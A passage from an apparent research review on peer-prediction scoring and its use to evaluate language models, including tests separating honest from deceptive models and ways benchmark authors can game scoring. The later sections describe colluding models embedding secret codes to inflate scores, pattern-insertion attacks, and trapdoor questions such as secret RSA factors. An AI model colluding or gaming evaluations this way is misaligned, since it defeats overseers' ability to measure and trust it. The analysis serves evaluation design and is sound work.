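The guarantee assumes infinitely many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Later researchers adapted the method to small groups, but most of their versions still ask for predictions as well as answers.

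### Comparing answers across many questions

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that needs no predictions, because it compares participants over several similar questions. A participant gains a point if its answer to one question matches its peer's answer to that question. It loses a point if the same answer matches the peer's answer to a different question. Two participants who always say "yes" gain and lose a point every time, so they score zero.

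A model that finds an error in a proof and reports it has a 40% chance of matching its peer. The peer calls only 20% of all proofs faulty, so the expected penalty is 0.2 and the expected net gain is 0.2. If the model instead calls the proof sound, it has a 60% chance of matching and an 80% chance of a penalty, for an expected net loss of 0.2.

According to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019), Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only two questions, but each must have two possible answers, and the participants' honest answers must be positively correlated. A later rule, Correlated Agreement, allows more than two possible answers per question. It counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same question more often than chance, even if they differ. The organizer must know which pairs of answers match or learn them from many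 questions.

### Determinant mutual information

Kong proposed a measure that avoids this learning problem. It starts from a table of the probabilities of every pair of answers. For a yes/no question, the determinant of this table is

P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes)

Determinant mutual information is the absolute value of this determinant. It is zero if the answers are unrelated. In the yes/no example, each kind of agreement has probability 0.34 and each kind of disagreement 0.16, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09.

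If a participant alters its answers, the determinant is multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so its size can't grow. Reversing a random quarter of the answers multiplies it by 0.5, and giving a constant answer multiplies it by 0. Swapping "yes" and "no" every time multiplies it by −1, which leaves its size unchanged, so a model that swaps every answer earns as much as an honest one, even if nobody else does the same. By contrast, the logarithmic rule penalizes a participant that lies while the others are honest, as long as the expert expects honest answers.

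The organizer sees only the answers, not the probabilities. Kong's payment rule divides the questions into two groups and, for a participant and each peer, makes a table for each group of how often each pair of answers occurs. The participant's payment is the product of the two tables' determinants, added up over all peers. In Kong's illustration with eleven yes/no questions, two participants who tend to disagree produce determinants of −6 and −4, so each earns 24. Using two separate groups means that unrelated answers earn zero on average. Squaring the determinant of a single table would be simpler, but it would pay for unrelated answers by chance because a square is never negative.

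The rule needs at least 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers, so four are enough for yes/no questions. The questions must be independent and look alike to the participants in advance. Participants must not communicate, and each must treat every question the same way. They don't need to share beliefs about how their answers are related, and the organizer doesn't need to know how the answers are related. Under these conditions, honesty is a best choice whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than incentive compatibility.

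Kong also showed that the payments can rank participants by how well their answers track the truth. This requires at least three informative participants, because two would always receive equal payments, and their answers must be independent given the truth. Differences in average payment are then proportional to differences in quality.

This result fails when models make the same errors. Suppose three models answer balanced yes/no questions with accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80%, and payments are scaled so that a model earns at most 1 on average from each pairing with another model. If their mistakes are independent, the best model earns 0.58 and the others earn 0.42 each. If the two weaker models always make the same mistakes, they earn 1.29 each, more than twice as much as the best model. All three models answer honestly, and none could gain by changing its answers.

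### How many questions a rule needs

No payment based on a fixed number of questions can equal Shannon mutual information on average, although that measure would be an obvious basis for payments and is never zero when the answers are related. Without exact equality, the argument for honesty holds only approximately. The probability of any particular set of results on k questions is a product of k probabilities from the table. The average payment must therefore be a polynomial of degree k or less, meaning a sum of terms that each multiply at most k of those probabilities. Shannon's formula is not a polynomial because it contains logarithms. The squared determinant for a yes/no question is a polynomial of degree four.

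Aznag and colleagues proved that no useful measure works with three questions or fewer. With four or five yes/no questions, the squared determinant is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six, other measures also work.

They also worked out which payments vary least from one batch of four yes/no questions to the next. Each participant receives 8/3 if the pair agree on "yes" twice and on "no" twice, or if they disagree on all four questions and each says "yes" twice. Each loses 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and receives nothing in all other cases. Two honest models that are each right 80% of the time receive an average of 0.13 each under this rule, but they receive nothing about 84% of the time. Four questions are enough to make honesty the best choice on average, but far too few to measure how good a model is.

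Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extended the result to more possible answers and checked the main proofs in Lean. If both participants choose from n answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient, so ratings from one to five need ten questions. If one participant rates from one to five and the other answers only yes or no, no rule of this kind can give the first participant any reward on average.

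With three or more possible answers, all of these rules also miss some relations between participants. Suppose two participants each grade essays as good, fair or poor. When the first says "poor", the probability of each grade from the second is the average of its probabilities when the first says "good" and when the first says "fair". The determinant is then zero, so honest participants earn nothing on average, even if their other grades are clearly related.

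A payment rule needs only four questions for any number of possible answers if it gives up part of the guarantee. Kong's four-question rule pays according to the squared differences between the actual probabilities of pairs of answers and what they would be if the answers were unrelated. Participants can't gain by relabelling answers or ignoring the questions, but they may still gain by merging answers. In Kong's example, two of a participant's three answers are equally informative about its peer. Using one label for both loses no information but raises the average payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

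Aznag and colleagues considered letting the number of questions vary. One of their rules needs at most three questions on average, but it creates a new way to cheat. If the participants give the same pair of answers to the first two questions, the questions continue until the first participant repeats its original answer, and the payment grows with the number of questions. The first participant is paid only after it repeats that answer, but it can earn as much as it likes by delaying it.

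The logarithmic rule of Qiu and colleagues avoids these limits and can score a single question, because the expert supplies the probabilities, but its guarantee depends on those probabilities being right.

### Planning answers across a batch

Kong's 2019 guarantee assumes that participants treat each question separately. A model that receives a whole batch of questions in one prompt could instead plan its answers together, as a reviewer might avoid rejecting every paper. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proved that such planning does no better than answering honestly when peers treat each question separately.

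The guarantee fails if the peers plan too. Suppose two participants answer four yes/no questions without considering them, and both give the pattern yes, no, yes, no. If the first two questions form one group and the last two form the other, both determinants equal 1, and each participant always earns 1. Two honest participants who always agree average only 1/4, because a determinant is zero whenever both questions in its group have the same answer. Neither participant using the pattern could earn more by changing only its own answers, so the pattern is an equilibrium that earns four times as much as honest answers, even though it is uninformative.

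Giving each participant the questions in a different random order prevents them from coordinating by position, but they could still coordinate on something in the questions. Kong mentions earlier work on such "cheap signals", with the example of participants who agree to report the first letter of each question. Their answers would match perfectly and, like honest answers, would vary from question to question.

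### When the average score is not what matters

All of these guarantees concern a participant's average score. Zhang and colleagues point out that many participants care about something else, such as a letter grade or a bonus for passing a threshold. A developer may likewise care more about its model finishing first, and a strategy with a lower average score but more variation may have a better chance of winning.

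One rule, the peer truth serum, gives a higher score for agreement on rarer answers. If an answer makes up a share R of all answers, agreeing on it scores 1/R. In the proof-checking example, agreeing that a proof is faulty scores 5 and agreeing that it is sound scores 1.25. An honest model averages 1.25 per proof and has an 8% chance of scoring 5. A model that calls every proof faulty averages only 1 but has a 20% chance of scoring 5, so it would do better than an honest model if it needed a 5 on a single proof.

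Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement. For every possible score, honesty must give at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy does. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers higher scores, however much they value each increase. They find that no existing rule meets this requirement without strong assumptions about how the answers are related.

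Any rule with bounded scores can meet this requirement if the organizer turns each score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. A rater can then only win or lose, and honesty gives the best chance of winning. Miller and colleagues had suggested such lotteries for raters who dislike risk. But a single win or loss gives very little information about how good the answers were. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

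Zhang and colleagues' own rule for yes/no questions, enforced agreement, returns to rewarding matching answers but fixes how often each answer may occur. For example, suppose the rule requires five "sound" and five "faulty" answers for ten proofs. If a model calls eight proofs sound, the rule changes three of those answers, chosen at random, to "faulty". The model therefore gains nothing by overusing the common answer. The rule meets the stronger requirement if participants' answers are positively correlated. In most of the yes/no settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, its scores responded more clearly to effort than those of other rules that meet the requirement. With more than two possible answers, it ensures only that dishonest answers don't raise the average score.

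The stronger requirement still concerns only a participant's own score. In a contest, each model's answers also help determine its rivals' scores, so a model rewarded for its rank may gain from an answer that lowers its own score if the answer lowers its rivals' scores by more.

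## Peer prediction tested on language models

Peer prediction requires the probability of one participant's answer given another's. For yes/no questions, an organizer can estimate this by counting how often each pair of answers occurs. Counting doesn't work for reviews or explanations, since two of them almost never match word for word. A language model can provide the probability instead, because it assigns one to any piece of text.

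### Probabilities for free text

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to reward people for writing informative reviews. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

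To score a review, the researchers put it in a prompt that asked the model to write a second review of the same paper. They then fed the model the real second review and recorded the probability it gave each token. Suppose the first review is vague, and the model gives the three tokens of a criticism in the second review probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.01 overall. If the first review makes the same criticism, the probabilities might rise to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 overall. The review that makes the criticism then scores ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.0, more than the vague one.

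Lu and colleagues proved that careful, honest reviewing is close to a best choice if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. If using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones lowers the average log score by at most ε, no reviewer can gain more than ε by being lazy or dishonest. But nobody can measure ε for real reviews, because the true probabilities are unknown.

Two reviews can also predict each other merely because they use similar phrasing or both summarize the abstract. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite every review in a standard format that left out style and summary. In a second version of the method, they also put the paper's abstract in the prompt, so that repeating it added little to a review's score.

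The researchers tested the method on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They computed the probabilities with Llama 2, using a version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Average scores fell when they replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, and when they deleted every second sentence.

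Lu and colleagues also replaced human reviews of the ICLR papers with reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The average score fell by 2.9 for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5, or by 5.4 and 9.2 when the prompt included the abstract. But the differences varied widely between reviews, with a standard deviation of about 20 without the abstract and 14 with it. They found that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which would mean a human review outscored its GPT-4 replacement only about 56% of the time, or 64% with the abstract. The method could reward good reviewers over many papers, but it is too noisy to judge a single review.

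### Small experts and large participants

Qiu and colleagues applied the logarithmic rule to competing language models. The expert first reads three earlier questions, each with the source's answer (under the name Alice) and the target's (under the name Bob). It then reads a new question with Alice's answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to Bob's actual answer. They record this probability again using a prompt that leaves out everything by Alice. Alice's score is the difference between the two log probabilities. Both prompts contain Bob's earlier answers, so Alice gets little credit for sharing stylistic habits that those answers already reveal.

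The theorems assume either shared beliefs or a very large group, so they don't strictly cover these experiments, most of which had a handful of participants and one expert.

The 37,079 questions came from existing tests such as MATH, MMLU and ARC, and covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The researchers turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the answer keys only to check results. Participants usually wrote several hundred words, so their reasoning affected the scores much more than their final answers did.

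Qiu and colleagues tested resistance to deception by telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. These participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction generally separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. When the same experts acted as judges and scored answers out of ten, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

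Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A weak juror depends more on the informant's testimony than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. Honest testimony therefore helps a weak juror more and false testimony does more damage, which widens the gap between the scores of honest and dishonest informants.

A more detailed test paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one. For some of the pairings, the table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, which would be 50% by chance.

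| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants | SmolLM-360M participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 65.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 80.6% | 65.7% |

The two smallest experts fit the explanation, but the Qwen2.5-3B expert doesn't, because it usually gave higher scores to the deceptive copy of the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B expert did best with participants much smaller than itself. Size alone is a poor guide to choosing an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers, so an organizer would still need a small answer key. Combining experts also helped, and larger combinations tended to do better than their best single expert.

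Models prompted to deceive may be easier to catch than models that learn to deceive, so the researchers also tested MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 that had learned to mislead people during training on human feedback. Smaller experts were again better at telling it apart from an honest model.

### Training on peer prediction scores

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to restore a model's accuracy. They first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original Llama answer questions, with one instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM-135M as the expert. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the less accurate model on 120,000 of these pairs to make the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely. This recovered most of the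 lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a judge recovered less, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger than the expert.

This is impressive for such a weak expert, but three of the four copies were honest, so a rule that just preferred typical answers might also have worked. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama, which suggests that the training removed deception without teaching the model to answer better.

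Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that peer prediction is robust to optimization pressure. But they computed all the scores before training began, so the model could not try new answers, see which ones scored well and produce more of them. Training that allowed this would be a much harder test.

### Honest answers and correct answers

The scores were much worse at detecting honest mistakes than deception. In a test with four participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With the largest of these experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, the best result of any method in the test.

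Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no quantity such as correctness tend to be low, which may explain small values but can't explain negative ones. One possible reason for the negative values is that three of the four participants were small models, whose weaker answers may have resembled one another.

The scores tracked accuracy better when the researchers averaged them over whole subjects, but the results varied widely by subject. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deception was also generally easier to detect in the sciences. The researchers suspect this is because models' beliefs differ less there, but they didn't test it. Unfortunately, the method did best in subjects such as mathematics, where people can often check answers with answer keys or programs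 instead.

### Collusion

With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher once two of the four participants were deceptive. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and the results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what one participant would gain by changing its answers while the others kept theirs. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, a participant scored higher on average by answering honestly, even when most participants were deceptive.

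These participants were told to deceive but had no plan for coordinating their answers, whereas real colluders could agree on a code. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, end every answer with the same word, chosen from a list of 1,000 by a secret rule that depends on the question. The expert can't infer the rule, but it may learn from earlier questions that the two last words always match. Once it sees Alice's word, it then raises its probability for Bob's from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1. This adds about ln(1,000), or 6.9, to Alice's score on every question, however bad the rest of her answer is.

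A fixed phrase would earn much less, because the expert already sees it in Bob's earlier answers. Rewriting answers before scoring them, as Lu and colleagues did, would remove an extra word at the end, but it might not remove a code hidden in the content, such as in the choice of examples. Copies of one model might not even need to communicate, since they could learn the same rule in training. Neither group of researchers tested this kind of code.

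### Asking whether two answers share a source

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) had a model read two texts, such as two summaries, and decide whether they describe the same source document. This verdict replaces the token probabilities, so the method works with commercial models that don't reveal them.

The classifier sees some real pairs, whose texts share a source, and some shuffled pairs, whose texts don't. The score is

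share of real pairs it accepts + share of shuffled pairs it rejects − 1

A classifier that accepts 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7. One that guesses gives 0.

With the best possible classifier, this score equals the total variation form of mutual information:

½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x) P(y)|

The two models in the earlier yes/no example agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones. The best classifier accepts a pair whenever the answers agree, so the score is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.18. As with Shannon's measure, a participant can't raise the true score by altering its own answer, and a poor classifier can only underestimate that score.

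Total variation can't exceed 1, but Shannon information has no upper limit, which makes large values of it very hard to confirm. If an organizer collects N pairs of answers and no answer repeats, there might be only about N² possible answers or vastly more, because repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. Robertson and Koyejo proved that an organizer who knows nothing else about the answers can't reliably confirm more than ln(2kN²) of Shannon information, where 1/k is an allowance for bad luck. With k = 20, confirming a value of 50 would take more than 11 billion pairs. The limit for total variation is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is above 0.999 with only ten pairs at the same k.

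This proof assumes the organizer can see only which answers repeat. It is a good reason to prefer a bounded measure, but it doesn't show that estimates based on a language model's probabilities must fail. Robertson and Koyejo relied on experiments for that.

### Detection scores and attacks

Robertson and Koyejo used seven sets of documents for summarizing, two sets of German texts for translation and one set of research papers for review. GPT-4o-mini wrote about thirty versions of each summary, translation or review under different instructions. Some instructions asked for faithful work or only a change of style, while others asked for distortion or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini was also the classifier.

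The researchers measured how often a pair of faithful outputs scored higher than a pair with one faithful output and one distorted or lazy one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.70 to 0.77 on the translations and summaries, but only 0.54 on the reviews. The same model acting as a judge, with access to the source, reached 0.65 to 0.74 on the translations and summaries and 0.48 on the reviews. Without the source, the judge could be badly wrong. On one set of news articles, it gave summaries with invented hints of conspiracy an average win rate of 0.78, compared with 0.12 for summaries written by people.

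Four attacks changed the appearance of summaries of Reddit stories but left their meaning mostly intact. One switched the case of every fifth character, another added a fixed string of X's, a third replaced formatting with short tags, and the fourth inserted codes at regular intervals. The detection score fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76 for the classifier, and from 0.69 to between 0.55 and 0.62 for an estimate of Shannon information based on token probabilities. The judge with access to the source scored between 0.54 and 0.67 after the attacks.

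The attacks still raised the classifier's average scores, and inserting codes raised them most. So patterns shared by two texts can increase the measure without making either text more informative. Robertson and Koyejo also warn about an attack they didn't test, in which models pack their answers with details from the source, useful or not. This would make the texts easy to match but tedious to read.

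### Using fewer comparisons

Comparing thirty versions of an output with one another takes 870 comparisons per document. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, reduced this number by predicting missing scores. The method treats the score of version i on document j as roughly θᵢ − bⱼ, where θᵢ is the version's quality and bⱼ is the document's difficulty. Once there are enough scores to estimate both, the formula predicts the remaining scores.

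A ranking based on a third of the scores for a set of medical papers had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on a much fuller set of scores. Using a third of the scores may reduce the number of comparisons by less than two thirds, though, because each score averages comparisons with all the other versions. If one comparison can count toward two versions' scores, a random third of the scores requires about 56% of the comparisons.

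Robertson argues that this straight-line formula suits the scores better than the curve in the Rasch model. The choice made little difference, with typical prediction errors of 0.121 for the straight line and 0.123 for the curve. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3 70B as the classifier gave a ranking of versions that correlated at 0.87 with the original. The ranking is therefore not specific to GPT-4o-mini, although both classifiers could still reward the same irrelevant similarities.

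### Peer Elicitation Games

In Peer Elicitation Games, Chen and colleagues used peer prediction to improve answers rather than rank models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct. Kong's determinant rule rewards the discriminators based on how their verdicts are related over a batch of eight questions. The generator gets a reward when the majority verdict matches the kind of answer it was aiming for, correct or incorrect.

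After each round, the method adjusts the probability that a discriminator gives each verdict, without changing the underlying model. It multiplies each probability by e^(ηg), where g measures how much that verdict would raise the payment and η sets the step size, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, η is 0.1, and g is 5 higher for "incorrect" than for "correct". The odds of "correct" fall from 1.5 to 0.91, and its probability falls to 0.48.

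Chen and colleagues proved that each discriminator's average reward approaches what it would have received from the best fixed strategy. The bound on the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. They also proved that the discriminators settle into honest reporting if they start close to it. The starting point matters because the determinant rule gives the same reward when every verdict is reversed.

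The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and ten rounds of adjustment. The discriminators' majority choice was right on 87.0% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, compared with 78.0% for the best earlier method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.7%. On GPQA, a harder science test with four options per question, it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

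The weaker discriminators improved most. On ARC-Challenge, one rose from 57.2% to 86.2%, while the strongest rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. A majority vote on the discriminators' original judgments was right only 70.7% of the time, so simple voting doesn't explain the gains. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the same three discriminators with a reward for plain agreement, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the determinant rule.

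### Whether answers agree because they are true

Two answers might predict each other because both are true, but also because the models that gave them belong to the same family or because most participants are honest. To test the last two explanations, Qiu and colleagues used honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, so that neither side had a majority and no two honest models came from the same family. Small experts still separated honest from deceptive answers best.

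This rules out the simplest version of the worry, but deception may be an easy case, because deceptive models can each invent a different wrong answer while honest models often reach the same right one. Shared honest mistakes may be harder to detect, since models that make the same mistake agree as closely as models that are right.

In the experiments on summaries and translations, GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the texts, so its general style can't explain why some versions scored higher than others. Robertson and Koyejo also counted versions that changed only the style as good, and the scores still separated the good group from the bad.

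Robertson and Koyejo's results for human writing are less reassuring. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2023, real human reviews scored 0.82, while faithful reviews by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90. Reviews that deliberately altered the papers' results scored 0.89, as did low-effort ones. Lu and colleagues had found the opposite, with human reviews scoring higher than those by GPT-4. However, they always used another human reviewer as the peer, while nearly all the peers in Robertson and Koyejo's experiment were versions of GPT-4o-mini. The two groups also used different measures, models and papers, but the most likely explanation is that a review scores well when its peers resemble it. Scoring the same reviews against both human and AI peers would test this.

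Peer Elicitation Games had the weakest control for mistakes the models share. Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' errors are independent once the true answer is known, and argue that this holds because the models run separately. But two of the three discriminators were built on Qwen models, and one of them was the same model as the generator. In one case from the paper, the generator gave a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behavior. All three discriminators accepted this wrong answer at first, and a majority of two still accepted it after the adjustments.

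Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, but none of these experiments separately examined questions on which most of the models make the same mistake. Researchers could use an answer key to find such questions, then check whether a model that avoids the mistake scores higher or lower than the models that make it.

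## What a question-writer gains from knowing the answer in advance

In MathDuels, The Token Games and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the competing systems write the questions, and each gains when its rivals fail them. The writer must also supply a correct answer, so it gains most from a question that only it can answer.

A strong author can write questions that its rivals fail because it is better at the subject. A weaker author can do the same by knowing something its rivals don't, as Fior tried to do in 1535 with a method he had inherited. A trapdoor question, which is easy to build from its answer but hard to solve from scratch, doesn't even require a method. Because the scoring rules count failures, a trapdoor question earns its author the same score as a question that takes real ability to write.

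### Two secret primes

Suppose an author multiplies the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051, then asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,051. A solver can try the primes in order and will reach 83 on the 23rd division. A program can still find two 309-digit primes and multiply them almost instantly, but the solver must then factor a number of about 617 digits.

*Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on factoring being much harder than multiplying. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a number of 896 bits, or 270 digits. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* new weaknesses at 1,024 bits but none at 2,048 bits, which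 is about 617 digits. At the end of November 2026, there were unconfirmed rumors that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor. A model that knew such a method could answer factoring questions on merit, but other question-writers could still exploit rivals that didn't know it.

The reasoning below is based on the published rules. Neither Marro and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report that a model asked a question like this, and neither group tested whether one would.

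### How the question passes the critique gate

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, all seven rivals may first challenge the question and the author's own answer. The author gives the number's two prime factors, with the smaller as its answer. A rival can multiply them and run a fast test to confirm that each is prime, so a claim that the answer is wrong would fail. A claim that the question is ambiguous would also fail, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes.

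That leaves the claim that the question is obscure, but the answer is complete enough to check. The rules require the author to give an answer that others can check, but not to explain how a solver could have found it.

The question therefore passes. A solver that admits failure loses, and so does one that guesses, because the author can submit the true factor as a witness. The author wins all seven results, which raises its strength rating. Marro and colleagues warn that their method could encourage developers to build models that specialize in adversarial questions, and their safeguard is to require authors to answer their own questions. It works against questions with no answer, but an author who began with the answer meets the requirement easily.

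*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives "What is the decryption of c?" as an example of a question that no model can feasibly answer, and treats "I don't know" as a valid response. Under the critique protocol, a solver that gives this response loses and the question's author wins.

### How the question earns credit in MathDuels

In MathDuels, every solver would get the factoring problem wrong, so it would go to the verifier. The problem has only one correct answer, and one division is enough to confirm it. The published formula has the verifier choose among the solvers' answers, so it is unclear what happens when all of them are wrong and the problem's author is right. Xu and colleagues do mention using the verifier when all solvers fail, so presumably the verifier can keep the author's answer.

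A few factoring problems can raise the author rating considerably, because that rating is an average of problem difficulties. Claude-Opus-4.6-high came fourth, with ratings of 2043 as a solver and 1307 as an author. If an author with the same ratings replaced five typical problems out of thirty with factoring problems, and the fit gave each of these a difficulty of 2800, its author rating would rise to about 1556 and its final rating from 1675 to about 1800, enough for third place. Even the best solver in the contest would have only about a 4% chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 2800.

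MathDuels limits author credit only when the author's answer is wrong. In that case, the problem can't count for more than the average difficulty of the problems the author answered correctly. The limit doesn't affect factoring problems, since the author answers them correctly. These problems also raise the average, so the author would get more credit for any hard problems it answered wrongly.

In the main MathDuels experiment, the models writing the questions could not run code, and a language model would struggle to find and multiply 309-digit primes without it. A developer could get around this by training its model on a few prepared examples.

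The Token Games is even more vulnerable to this, because a function that tests whether a number is a factor is exactly the kind of puzzle it requires. Running the program would confirm the author's solution, and there is no verifier to reject the puzzle.

### What a sandbox prevents

The same question wouldn't work in SKATE, because the sandbox has to produce the answer from the question alone. Code that searched for the factors of a 617-digit number would not finish, and putting the primes in the code would reveal them to every solver.

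An author that knows a shortcut could still use a calculation that is easy for a computer but slow for a model without tools. The Python expression pow(5, 7874, 8051) raises 5 to the power 7,874 and gives the remainder after division by 8,051. An author that knows 8,051 is 83 × 97 also knows that the remainders repeat each time the exponent increases by 82 × 96 = 7,872, so the result is the same as for 5², which is 25. A solver has to factor 8,051 before it can use the shortcut, and with larger primes that could take far too long. Gould and colleagues give a similar expression, with a modulus of only 143, as an example of a suitable SKATE question.

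A question-writer can also ask for an output it has memorized. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The hash of "hello" under MD5, a common hash function, begins with 5d41402a and appears on many web pages, so a model may have memorized it without being able to calculate it. Rival models may have memorized it too, but a developer could train its own model on the hashes of a few hundred words chosen in secret.

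SKATE's prompt makes this harder by restricting question-writers to Python's built-in functions. The value that Python's built-in hash function gives for text normally changes each time the program starts, so the question-writer would have to write out a hash function in full. Any other long calculation with a stored result would work as well.

SKATE also requires question-writers to answer their own questions. A writer that answers without its notes loses the shortcut for 8,051 unless it finds the factors again, but it would still have the hash memorized.

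### Private facts, hidden readings and known weaknesses

A question-writer can defeat rivals with obscure facts, without using any mathematics. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates. They also proved a rough lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. A question-writer with a private list of birthdays could defeat most rivals but would learn very little about their abilities.

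A question whose answer is someone's birthday is easier to challenge than one whose answer is a prime factor, because a rival can't verify the birthday from the question alone. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a question-writer who gave no public source could lose if a rival claimed the question was too obscure.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tries to exclude such questions through two of its guidelines for question-writers. Questions should not rely on results from work that isn't publicly accessible, and their complexity should not come solely from a computation. The first rule would have disqualified Fior's problems, since del Ferro never published his method, and the second would probably exclude the factoring question. Guidelines like these are useful when question-writers share the organizer's aims, but a competitor has an incentive to look for borderline cases, and somebody would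 have to rule on each one.

An author can also write a question with two plausible readings and base its answer on the less obvious one. The critique gate and the MathDuels verifier are meant to remove such questions. They are less likely to remove a question that has only one correct reading but is easy to misread. The Leipzig guidelines give the example of a variable named π that a model mistakes for the number π. A wrong answer to such a question shows only that the solver misread it.

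Knowing a rival's weaknesses is more legitimate, because finding weaknesses is one purpose of these contests. On one SKATE question, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right every time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was never right, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall. Such a question is informative, but if a question-writer asked many variations of it, the ranking would mostly measure one narrow weakness.

A developer gains the most general advantage by seeing the questions before the contest. It could write questions in private, test them on its rivals' public models, keep the ones those models fail, and train its own model to reproduce those questions and answers on request. The organizer would then see a model that appears to be skilled at writing hard questions. Nothing in the questions would look suspicious, because they need not contain a trapdoor or an obscure fact.

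### How SKATE's authors used information about their rivals

The information that Gould and colleagues gave authors about earlier rounds came in five levels. Four models played one game at each level:

| Level | Own earlier questions | Own scores on them | Rivals' scores on them | Rivals' questions and all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-info baseline | No | No | No | No |
| Historical tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
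| Historical performance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full personal context | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full context | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sonnet 3.5 came first and Claude Haiku 3 came last at every level. Question-writers that saw their own scores adjusted the difficulty of their questions, but seeing their rivals' scores made little further difference. These were 2024 models playing a single game at each level, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do with the same information.

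The researchers also looked for questions that favored the model that wrote them, in the main game with six models. After they removed questions on which the writer scored 55% or less, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 each outscored the other models by more on its own questions than on any other model's. Sonnet 3.5 nearly did, and Haiku 3.5 had no questions left. Gould and colleagues conclude that models can write questions that favor themselves.

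The filter could produce this result on its own. Suppose an author and a rival each answer half of all questions correctly, independently of each other. If the organizer keeps only the questions the author got right, the author scores 100% on them and the rival still scores 50%. The author appears to have an advantage even though it had no special knowledge when it wrote the questions. A better test would start with the same questions and keep only those that some other model could answer. If that model gained as much as the author had, the filter would explain the whole effect.

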